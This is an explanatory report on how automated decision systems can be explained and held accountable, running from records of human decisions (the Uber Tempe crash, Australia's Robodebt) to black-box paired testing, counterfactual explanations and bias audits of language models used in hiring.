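# Kinds of explanation for automated systems, from records of human decisions to the inside of the model

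## What it means to explain an automated system

An automated system is software, or a machine that runs software, that makes or supports decisions a person would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a doctor should see first, or when a car should brake. Explaining such a system means giving somebody information that makes its behaviour, or one of its decisions, understandable. For example, a bank that has refused a loan could name the manager who bought the scoring software, work out what income would have changed the decision, or produce a record of the calculation the software ran that day. It could also describe how the developers built the software, or print out every number inside it. People would ordinarily call all of these explanations, but they draw on different sources and are useful to different people.

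A small invented lender will serve as the example throughout. It scores each applicant with one formula, in which income and debts are in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − debts + 2 × years in work − 5 (only for residents of district D)

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant from D with an income of 40, debts of 6 and 4 years in work scores 20 − 6 + 8 − 5 = 17, so the lender refuses the loan. Someone with the same income, debts and work record who lives outside D scores 22 and gets the loan.

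### Models, systems and the people who answer for them

The formula is the model, which is the trained or programmed function that turns inputs into an output. The system is the model and everything else that helps produce the decision. Here that means the application form, the database that supplies the debts figure, the rule that a score of 20 is enough, the program that writes the refusal letter, and any loan officer who can overrule the score.

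In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions of the two terms are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the boundary between them. For today's neural networks (models made of very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets), they propose that the model is the trained numbers plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system also needs at least an interface to the outside world. Under this definition, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot belong to the system, not the model. The distinction between model and system can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat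 of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model because components of the app had drawn the material out. Sun and colleagues do not count people as parts of a system, but including them helps with questions of accountability, since a mistyped income can spoil a loan decision as easily as a bad formula can.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, distinguishes two kinds of organisation. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the lender bought its score from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that wrote the formula for its own use is both.

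Accountability is harder to define. Scholars and politicians often use the word to cover transparency, fairness, responsibility and other good things. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, in Bovens's view, the actor is merely providing information. Publishing information is not enough either, because openness does not guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it. A lender that posted its formula on its website would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if a forum could question it about district D and act on the answer.

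Joshua Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, applies this to software. He treats accountability as answerability: who answers, to whom, and for what. This requires organisations to keep records of how they created a system and how it ran, and he points out that such records are accounts in the literal sense. His opening example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost soon after its launch in June 1996. Investigators traced the loss to a routine that tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format, and that the rocket did not need after liftoff. This technical explanation was about as complete as anyone could want, but it did not settle who should answer for the failure. Nobody held any individual or any part of the development team directly responsible. Responsibility fell in part on programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, many of whom could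 have exposed the fault beforehand.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Andrew Kun, 2025) sometimes describes the AI itself as the agent that a forum questions and sanctions, and sometimes puts a responsible party in its place. The second reading is safer, because a fine or a dismissal works on companies and people but not on a scoring formula, which has no money or job to lose.

### One decision, or the system in general

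An account of an automated system can describe its general rules, as in "The lender takes five points off everyone in area D", or explain one decision, as in "You would have got the loan if you had lived elsewhere". *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, uses the word "explanation" only for the second. It compares setting out a system's rules to explaining how gravity works.

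When a lender's formula is short, anyone who has it and the applicant's figures can work out the decision. Nobody can do that by hand for a large neural network, so a general description of the network may not help explain a particular refusal. Inferring the general rule from one decision is harder still, because even a candid refusal letter contains nothing about how the lender treats other applicants. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some discrimination shows up only in the statistics of many decisions, but that such statistics cannot establish blame or innocence in any single decision.

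### Bryson's six kinds

The classification that gives the subject its most useful starting point comes from a blog post. In September 2019 the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, listed five kinds that she thought worth having and one that she did not. In her order, with the lender added:

1. The human actions that led to a company's selling or running the system. For the lender: who proposed the deduction for D, who signed it off, and on what grounds.
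2. Probing, that is, feeding in related inputs and watching when the output changes. This works on a system whose inside is completely hidden. Someone who had never seen the formula could find the deduction by sending in the same application with a different address.
3. Logs of the inputs a system received and the decisions it took, on the model of an aircraft's flight recorder. The lender's log would hold the figures 40, 6, 4 and D, the score of 17 and the refusal.
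4. Representations that people can read, such as if-then rules, logic or decision trees. The lender's formula is one. Bryson warns that large ones may defeat their readers anyway, much as few people can look at an orchestral score and know how it sounds.
5. Simpler models fitted to opaque ones, now usually called surrogate models. If the lender used a neural network, an analyst could fit a short formula to the network's decisions and read that instead. Bryson thinks people explain themselves in much the same way, by guessing at their own motives with a model they have partly learned from others.
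6. "Deep explanation", an account of what every weight in a neural network does.

The last item came out of an argument at a summit in Tallinn that week. By Bryson's account, the physicist Steve Hsu said that nobody could explain AI. When other panellists objected, he retreated to the narrower claim that deep explanation was impossible, because nobody knows what each weight is for. Bryson did not dispute that it was impossible, but answered that such an explanation would be useless even if we had it.

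She wants the law to distinguish among the other five. She would make an account of human actions mandatory for all commercial AI, and she thinks the rest of commercial software should have one too. She recommends probing and logs a little less firmly, saying that any AI that interacts with, or affects decisions about, people who did not build it should "probably" have them. In her closing summary, she says either one might be enough. She advises that a robot's logs be overwritten regularly, because the robot picks up personal data by accident, while a tax or loan service might keep its logs for some years, well secured. She would leave readable representations and surrogate models to the vendors and their lawyers.

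That last concession applies only if someone holds vendors accountable for what their systems do, so that they weigh transparency against performance at their own risk. This doesn't always happen. Kroll observes that software vendors often disclaim liability, and that product safety law makes liability hard to establish. The case for letting a vendor choose how much to explain is much weaker when the vendor can avoid the consequences.

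Bryson counts documentation among the records that people should keep of their own work, so the list does not include it as a separate item. This report discusses it separately below because a general description of a system and a record of what somebody decided on a certain day are different kinds of evidence, and can contradict each other.

### The bank audit

Bryson argues against deep explanation by analogy. An auditor examining a bank asks for its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. The accountant can also testify in court, but the testimony is something like a surrogate model, a reconstruction that is only as good as the accountant's memory, understanding and honesty. In the same post, she compares a network's weights to the molecules of a table, which nobody worries about when setting out plates. She objects in both cases that the detail is at the wrong level.

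The longer version is in a handbook chapter of the same year. Bryson (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that what matters for justice is whether humans did the right things. Company law already copes with organisations run by brains that nobody can read, and it does so through audit trails and witnesses who can show that people followed proper procedures. Developers of AI, she goes on, make choices that they can easily write down, even when a learning algorithm does part of the work:

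- which algorithm to use, and which data to train it on;
- when to call the training good enough for release;
- how to test for that, and whether to go on testing afterwards.

A regulator can ask for those records, so it doesn't need to know how the algorithm works inside, just as a traffic authority doesn't need to master the physics of torque to regulate bicycles. In her later slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation*, Bryson says that auditors should examine how humans behave when they build, train, test, deploy and monitor AI, rather than the micro details.

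The lender example shows why this is appealing and where it might fail. A regulator would learn far more about fault from the minutes of the meeting that approved the deduction for D than from the number −5. But that number is a weight, and in this case anyone who looks can see it. Suppose the lender replaced the formula with a neural network trained on past loans, and the network learned to mark down residents of D without anyone deciding that it should. There would be no record of this in any minutes, though probing might catch it if someone thought to vary the address.

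Bryson's argument therefore holds only if records of human conduct and outside tests together reveal everything about the model that a regulator has reason to care about. Bryson herself says that developers do not always keep the records, and there is evidence on both sides about whether outside tests miss things that inspecting the network would find. She was also arguing only against the demand for an account of every weight. That demand is extreme, and researchers can learn things about the inside of a network without meeting it.

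### Two other ways to divide the subject

Doshi-Velez and colleagues had made nearly the same comparison two years earlier, arguing that explanation doesn't require tracing the bits through a computer, just as it doesn't require tracing signals through a person's neurons. They define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced or determined the result, by answering at least one of three questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

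The answers can emphasize different factors. For the refused applicant, income contributes 20 points, years in work 8, debts −6 and the district −5, so a list of factors in order of size puts the district last. Yet the lender would have approved the loan without it. A letter that named "income, employment history and existing debts" as the main factors would be accurate, but it would omit the district, which the applicant most needed to know about.

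On this view, one can explain a decision without looking inside the model. To find out whether race influenced a loan decision, one changes the race in the application and keeps everything else the same. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that if the outcome changes and the use of race was improper, the law requires nothing further. They add that designers must build the system to store the data from each decision, and that explanation is easiest when people know in advance which factors they will want to ask about. They don't want explanations for every decision, because explanations take effort. Society tends to demand one when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect an error.

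The definition doesn't require an explanation to mention the people behind the system. "You were refused the loan because of your district" fully satisfies it without mentioning whoever chose the deduction. Bryson would make that person's conduct the only required part of an explanation.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, took the affected individual as their starting point. Their joint guidance, in the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, names six types:

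| Type | What it covers | What the refused applicant might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | the reasons for the decision, in plain language | the four factors and the sum |
| Responsibility | who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | the team that reviews refusals |
| Data | which data went into the decision, and into training | the figures used and their sources |
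| Fairness | steps taken against bias, and whether the person received equal treatment | how similar applicants outside D fared |
| Safety and performance | accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | how often the score has been wrong |
| Impact | effects on the individual and on society | what a refusal means for the applicant |

Each type includes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation governed the system well across its design and use, and outcome-based explanations, which make clear what happened in a particular decision. The ICO does not expect every recipient to get all six types. The ICO (2026) has since consulted on updated guidance about automated decisions. In the draft, it tells organisations not to confuse people with overly technical accounts of algorithms or code, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*.

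The ICO's six types do not match Bryson's six kinds, because she sorts explanations by where the information comes from and the ICO sorts them by what an individual may want to know. Responsibility comes close to her human actions, but a fairness explanation would have to draw on probing, logs and records of who decided what. The ICO describes the main aim of explaining as "justifying a particular result" to the individual, and the organisation that made the decision also writes the justification. If the lender says it treats all districts fairly, somebody still has to check that claim against evidence of the kinds Bryson lists.

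### Four people ask about the same refusal

Yiheng Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that explanations differ in what they let their recipients change, and that people who ask for "an explanation" without saying what it is for will misunderstand each other. Job titles are only a rough guide to what someone wants. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) points out that a developer may become a validator during an audit. Even a single refused loan can lead people to ask for very different explanations.

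The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan, whether it had the right figures, and what would get the loan approved. Under the formula, the applicant could reach 20 points with an income of 46, debts of 3, another year and a half in work, or a different address. The applicant may also ask who can review the case, and whether neighbours across the district line are treated the same way.

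The lender's engineer asks whether the software did what its designers specified, including whether the debts figure arrived in thousands. The engineer also asks whether the deduction for D makes the score better at predicting who will repay, and how removing it would affect other applicants. Kroll distinguishes two senses of "correct": whether a system follows the rules its makers laid down, and whether those are the right rules. The engineer can prove that a score of 17 is correct in the first sense, but deciding whether the rules are right takes more than engineering.

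A regulator cares more about the pattern of decisions than about this applicant. It wants to know how many people in D the lender refused who would have passed without the deduction, and whether the district stands in for something the lender may not use, such as ethnicity. It also wants to know who chose five points, what evidence they had, and whether anyone tested the effect before the score went live.

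A court deciding a dispute needs to know what happened in that case. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) notes that courts are used to getting this as a story, much as a doctor would recount how they reached a diagnosis. In the lender's case, the story has to cover which version of the formula ran that day, which figures it received, whether a loan officer saw the result and could have overruled it, and whether the lender or a company that sold it the score is at fault. The judge will also want to know whether anyone could have altered the records since.

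## Records of what people decided and did

Before the lender could refuse anyone, its staff had to decide what the score was for, which past loans to consult and which facts about an applicant to count. They also chose 20 as the pass mark. Somebody tested the formula or skipped the tests, and somebody approved it. Steps like these usually leave records, such as a project proposal, a spreadsheet of results, the minutes of a meeting or an email from a colleague who thought five points was too many. Once the score is in use, the records also include complaints and notes of what the staff changed in response.

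Even a choice that looks technical, such as the lender's pass mark, can need this kind of record. The code would show that the mark is 20, but not why. A high mark turns away people who would have repaid, and a low one accepts people who won't. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) discuss a tool that screens for child abuse, where errors are more serious. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. They regard the balance between the two errors as a question about the values of whoever builds the tool.

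### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that outsiders can ask the people behind an automated system why they trust it, and can criticise their reasons. Those people built the software for a purpose and at some point decided that it was fit for that purpose, so they must have such reasons. Kroll calls the common claim that nobody can understand a complex automated system a category error. When outsiders can't get the reasons, Kroll blames the power of those who control the system, not its complexity. Aircraft are complex too, and their makers still give strong guarantees of safety.

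He wants demands for transparency to cover the whole design process. A reviewer would ask:

- who set the requirements, and how;
- which alternatives the designers considered, and why they rejected them;
- whether the harm would have happened under every alternative or only under some;
- how anyone knows that the system meets its requirements in practice.

For the lender, the question about alternatives matters most, because a formula without the district might have predicted repayment almost as well and avoided the penalty. In Kroll's own lending example, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers are good risks, because people with higher incomes tend to dress better. He thinks a proper review should reject such a model however strong the correlation, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

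The argument is weaker for systems whose makers decided very little. Kroll concedes that developers often apply a learning algorithm to a pile of data without considering what the result should capture. He answers that this is also a choice, and calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. That may settle who is at fault, but a regulator still wouldn't know what the model has learned. Kroll doesn't claim otherwise, and he also wants people to measure systems in use. He writes that information about design decisions "is always available", but also that the people who need it for review generally can't get it. Both can be true, because a company can have the information and refuse to share it.

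Kroll's later work develops the idea as traceability. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) describes it as connecting records of how people built a system, and of what it did, to its purpose and the decisions behind it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats it as linking outcomes back to design choices, uses of data and responsible parties. An investigator tracing the refused loan would work backwards, using the log to find which version of the formula ran that day and the version history to find when the −5 first appeared. The change request from that date would identify the person who wanted the deduction and the manager who approved it, and the attached analysis would give their grounds. If the lender never kept change requests, the investigator could trace the deduction only to the date it was added.

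A complete trail can also lead to a bad reason. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a definition from engineering standards under which each element of a software product should establish its reason for existing. But the paper argues that the traced record can't settle whether an element has done so. In the lender's case, somebody still has to judge whether the analysis justified five points.

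### Making the records on purpose

Raji, Smart and their co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed that companies produce this evidence deliberately, by having a team of employees audit each system before launch. The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its effects on society.
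2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who worked on the system and what each person contributed, so that a later inquiry knows whom to ask. They interview the engineers, review the existing history of the project, and start a list of the ways in which the system could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors check which documents the team should have produced and which it did, including model cards and datasheets, which describe a model and its training data.
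4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, keep the results, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors and engineers agree on a plan for reducing the risks. The auditors gather everything into a design history file and write a summary report.

US law requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, with evidence that they followed set procedures at each stage of design, from the first requirements to later changes. Raji and colleagues want a similar file for algorithms, from which someone could reconstruct the key decisions.

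An invented consultancy and its two invented clients illustrate the audit method. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when a customer smiles. The auditors find that nearly 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and that the booth may not work for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. The consultancy might then retrain the model or leave the smile trigger off by default. The example shows what records an audit would leave, but because the case is invented, it can't show that the method catches failures in practice.

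The great advantage of records from before a launch is that nobody could have written them to fit a later accident. Some of that advantage is lost when documents are missing, because the auditors may then make the product team write them retrospectively, or write the missing documents themselves. Such a document may be accurate, but a regulator should treat it as a recollection.

Bryson has described audits under EU law in similar terms. According to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, a 2026 account of one of her talks, she said that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers areas including recommender systems and targeted advertising, both provide for audits, but that nobody will audit what each neuron in a network is doing. The audits examine process, checking whether the company followed best practice, what tests it ran,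 and how it knew the system was ready for release. She summed up the AI Act as a demand for "decent DevOps", the routine discipline of building, testing and running software, from anyone whose system could alter people's lives.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict her path. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds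 before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed in this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before impact.

Nearly all of that came from the car's data and cameras. The investigators turned to Uber's documents and staff to learn about the company's part in the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the investigators that this change allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

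Uber also had a camera pointing at each operator, and a rule against using phones. Managers said they spot-checked the footage infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's footage before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture, including poor oversight of operators, had contributed to her distraction, a finding that nobody could have reached by studying the driving software.

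Uber's software was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. An engineer could have found the gap by examining the software, but only the training records and interviews established that the company was aware of the hazard.

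Kroll's question about alternatives has an unusually good answer in this case, because Uber could have kept the Volvo's own automatic braking with some engineering work. That braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies explained that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on the commands, and both systems now run together.

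### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme, an automated process for recovering welfare payments that the department thought people should not have received. Without needing a neural network, the process took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Anyone whose average was higher had to show that they had not under-reported, or repay money. Someone who earned $26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would average $1,000 a fortnight, so a truthful report of no income would look as if they had concealed $1,000.

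The Australian government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). It kept the scheme going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

A tester could have exposed the arithmetic in an afternoon by entering an uneven income. Finding out what officials knew took a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers. The government gave the commission over 958,000 documents. The commission heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which includes the preface to the commission's findings.

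The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation, quotes the royal commission's central findings. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a written proposal. The proposal did not mention averaging, which the officials behind it intended to use. It also left out advice from a second department, Social Services, that using averages in this way was unlawful. The royal commission found that these omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both matters and was central to drafting the proposal's language. Inspecting the software would not have uncovered the misleading proposal, because it was a Cabinet paper.

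Officials had raised doubts before that. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director agreed, but felt time pressure to push it forward. Warnings like this matter when assigning blame because they show that people had a chance to stop.

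### Who writes the records

Robodebt is also the best evidence against relying on an organisation's own papers. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme. The Ombudsman's office received the unfavourable legal advice from 2014 in a document that also contained newer, favourable advice. It came with an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, which had since been revised. The royal commission found that explanation false. Officials deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed it. Without them, the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran for more than two further years. Kroll writes that oversight is no oversight at all if the organisation under review can falsely demonstrate compliance.

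Records can mislead without anybody lying. Uber kept a note of a spot-check only when it found a breach, so its file would look the same whether it had found 18 breaches in 20 checks or 18 in 2,000. Missing records are just as hard to interpret. SBS reported that a Social Services lawyer who reviewed the matter noted no evidence that her department had shared its advice with Human Services before the scheme began. The royal commission nevertheless found that Withnell knew of the legal objection. Both may be right, since someone may have passed on the objection in conversation without writing it down.

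Witnesses' accounts also need checking. The operator in Tempe told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. This could be checked against two sets of records that she could not edit. Records from her video app providers showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip, and the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it near the time of the crash.

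Even an honest and complete record may show responsibility divided so widely that nobody answers for anything, as happened with the Ariane rocket. Robodebt passed through two departments, a minister and a Cabinet committee. Kroll proposes making leaders explicitly responsible in advance for what their organisations produce. Bryson places liability on the company as a whole and thinks it is a mistake to place it on individual programmers.

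The opposite danger is that one person gets all the blame. Kroll notes that people often attribute accidents in autonomous systems to "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. He cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her metaphor, the nearest operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, which protects the technology and its makers.

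Tempe fits the idea only in part. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. The car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, when she could do almost nothing. But she had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had control, but Uber had arranged the job so that it was easy to lose attention and nobody was likely to notice. Without the company's records, only her part in the crash would have been visible.

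### Making the records harder to control

A legal duty to keep records helps because a missing file is then itself a breach, as it is under the medical device rules. In an industry without such a duty, a company that writes nothing down may be better off than a careful competitor whose minutes contain an awkward warning.

Outside investigators who can compel people to produce documents can compare those the organisation would rather keep apart. The royal commission had the lawyers' instructions, which the Ombudsman, though independent, did not. Even so, the royal commission's work led to few consequences for individuals. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers and that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared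 the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Similarly, the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

Insiders may report problems sooner than any inquiry can. Bryson says that someone who sees a problem may have a moral obligation to blow the whistle. But Macdonald reports that public servants told the royal commission they felt silenced when they raised concerns about Robodebt, and that some left the service. Uber encouraged its operators to report one another, and its managers mostly checked footage after such reports. When Uber took the second person out of the car, it removed the colleague best placed to report the remaining operator.

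### The lender's file on district D

Suppose a regulator obtains everything the lender holds about its deduction for district D. An analyst had proposed deducting five points after finding that 12 of 100 past borrowers in D had defaulted, compared with 8 of 100 elsewhere. A colleague replied that most of the loans in D dated from the year a local factory closed. The test report included one accuracy figure for all applicants and none for D. A manager approved the change two days later.

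The file shows the regulator that the lender chose the penalty deliberately, on thin evidence, after a warning, and without measuring whom it would affect. The formula alone couldn't show this, because the −5 would look the same if the lender had studied 10,000 loans over ten years. However, the file doesn't show how many people the penalty has kept from getting a loan, or whether the district is a proxy for ethnicity, so the regulator also needs the loan decisions themselves.

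If the lender had used a neural network instead of the formula, the file would still show which loans the network was trained on, whether anyone compared refusals by district before release, and what the lender did when residents complained. If nobody made the comparison, the regulator could fault the lender for that, but it would not yet know whether the network marks down people from D.

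## Testing the system from outside

A regulator can find out whether the lender's neural network marks down people from D without seeing the network or the lender's files. Bryson calls this method probing. It is more often called black-box testing, because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Economists had already used it on human employers, sending them matched job applications under different names.

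### A paired test, step by step

1. **Choose the cases.** The regulator draws 1,000 past applications at random, so that the test covers the kind of people who actually apply.
2. **Vary one input.** It makes two copies of each application, one with an address in D and one with an address outside.
3. **Hold the rest fixed.** Income, debts and years in work stay the same within each pair, and so do the layout of the form and the version of the network.
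4. **Repeat.** The regulator submits all 2,000 copies and records the decisions.
5. **Estimate the effect and its uncertainty.** It counts the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions.

Suppose the network approves only the outside copy in 60 pairs and only the D copy in 10. The gap in approval rates is (60 − 10) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points. If the address made no difference, about 35 of the 70 split pairs would favour each copy. McNemar's test, a standard check, gives (|60 − 10| − 1)² / (60 + 10) = 34.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3.4 to 6.6 points.

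In the test, only the address differs within each pair, so the address must account for the gap. Refusal rates from the lender's records could not show this, because people in D may also earn less.

The result of a test depends on which cases the tester chooses. Under the lender's original formula, the five-point deduction changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score at least 20 but less than 25. A tester who sent only excellent applications would find no difference between the districts.

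### Counterfactual explanations

A paired test measures how a system treats many people. To explain one refusal, a tester can search for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would have led to an approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people the result of that search. In their example, a bank tells a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can understand this explanation without learning how the model works. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted this form of explanation in principle.

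The search is an optimisation problem. Call the applicant's data x, the altered data x′, the model f and the target score y′. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target score. The second part, d, measures how far the altered application is from the real one, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is small, the lowest total comes from leaving the application almost unchanged and missing the target. The method therefore raises λ until the score of the best x′ is close enough to the target. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, since these can lead to different answers.

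They calculate d by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. A change of 5 counts for less in a feature that varies widely. This kind of sum also favours answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

Suppose that among the lender's applicants the typical variation is 10 for income, 2 for debts and 3 for years in work. The refused applicant scored 17 and needed 20. Any of four changes would have been enough:

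| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 6, to 46 | 20 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 |
| Debts down by 3, to 3 | 20 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| 1.5 more years in work, making 5.5 | 20 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 |
| An address outside D | 22 | the lender must choose |

With λ at 0.01, leaving the application unchanged gives a loss of 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. This is less than the 0.6 for a higher income, so the search would return an application that is still refused. With λ at 1, leaving the application unchanged gives a loss of 9, so the search would return the higher income instead.

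The distance formula fails for the address. It divides by each feature's median deviation, which is zero for the address if most applicants live outside D. Someone at the lender therefore has to decide how large a change moving house is, and a large enough figure will keep a change of address from ever being the closest counterfactual.

If the lender writes only that an income of 46,000 would have secured the loan, it tells the truth but conceals the applicant's best ground for complaint. It can defend leaving out the applicant's address, since few people would move house to get a loan. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time, but the most practical advice can be useless to someone who wants to contest the decision. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest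 one. This is an improvement, although the organisation that holds the model will usually choose which ones to give.

Their own experiment gives a good reason to keep sensitive features in the search. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. Then they looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the three White students, the changes involved only the exam score. For the two Black students, they also included changing race to White. The choice of distance mattered a great deal. When it ignored how much each feature normally varies, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student, although none of the five had more than 3.7.

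Despite the paper's title, the search is easiest for someone who has the model itself, because standard optimisers need to calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. An outsider with only an application form has to use trial and error. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, also work by altering inputs, but they estimate how much each feature contributed to the output.

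### Paired tests of hiring models

Many recent paired tests put a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, in the role of a recruiter. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. Fourteen models rated every profile yes or no for a phone interview.

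The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, after correction for the number of models tested. Across three OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2026, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to roughly zero. The results of auditing one version may therefore not hold for the next.

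A test's result also depends on what the model is asked to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, whether the prompt cast it as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer models favoured women when deciding whom to interview. The two studies used different sets of models, so they don't contradict each other. An employer that tested a model only on interview decisions would not know whether its salary estimates favoured men or women.

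Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. How much this result shows depends on the sensitivity of the test, so they planted artificial disparities in some of the data. Their method reliably found the large ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a ranking penalty for one group, and they could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

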